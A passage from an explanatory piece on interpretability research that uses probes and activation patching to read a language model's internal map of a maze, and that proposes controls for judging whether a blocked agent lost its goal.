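The decoded map does not exactly match the one the model acts on, though. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. If the probe had recovered the model's beliefs perfectly, the decoded map should have predicted the model's moves at least as well as the real maze did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model represents positions imprecisely and that forcing the probe to choose one square loses information. The probe's estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off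 by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

Reading information from a model's internal activity also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Changing one layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the maze description or just before the answer.

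Probe results also depend on when the probes are applied. Between the start and end of the model's written reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the probes' accuracy at predicting the next move rose from about 42% to 66%. The goal's location becomes harder to decode even in ordinary runs, perhaps because the model has already decided what to do. An experimenter who probed an agent only after it had reasoned about a block might mistake this decline for the loss of a goal. Comparing the results with those from unblocked runs probed at the same stage would help prevent this mistake.

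With that control, an experimenter could probe failed runs at every obstacle size. If the goal stays as readable as in unblocked runs but the decoded route is wrong, the agent probably lacked the ability to find its way. If the goal becomes harder to read only after large obstacles, that would be some evidence that the agent had lost the goal, though a probe trained on unblocked runs might also work poorly in unfamiliar situations. Training the probe on some blocked runs would help. This requires access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers can do it with open-weight models but usually not with the strongest commercial ones.
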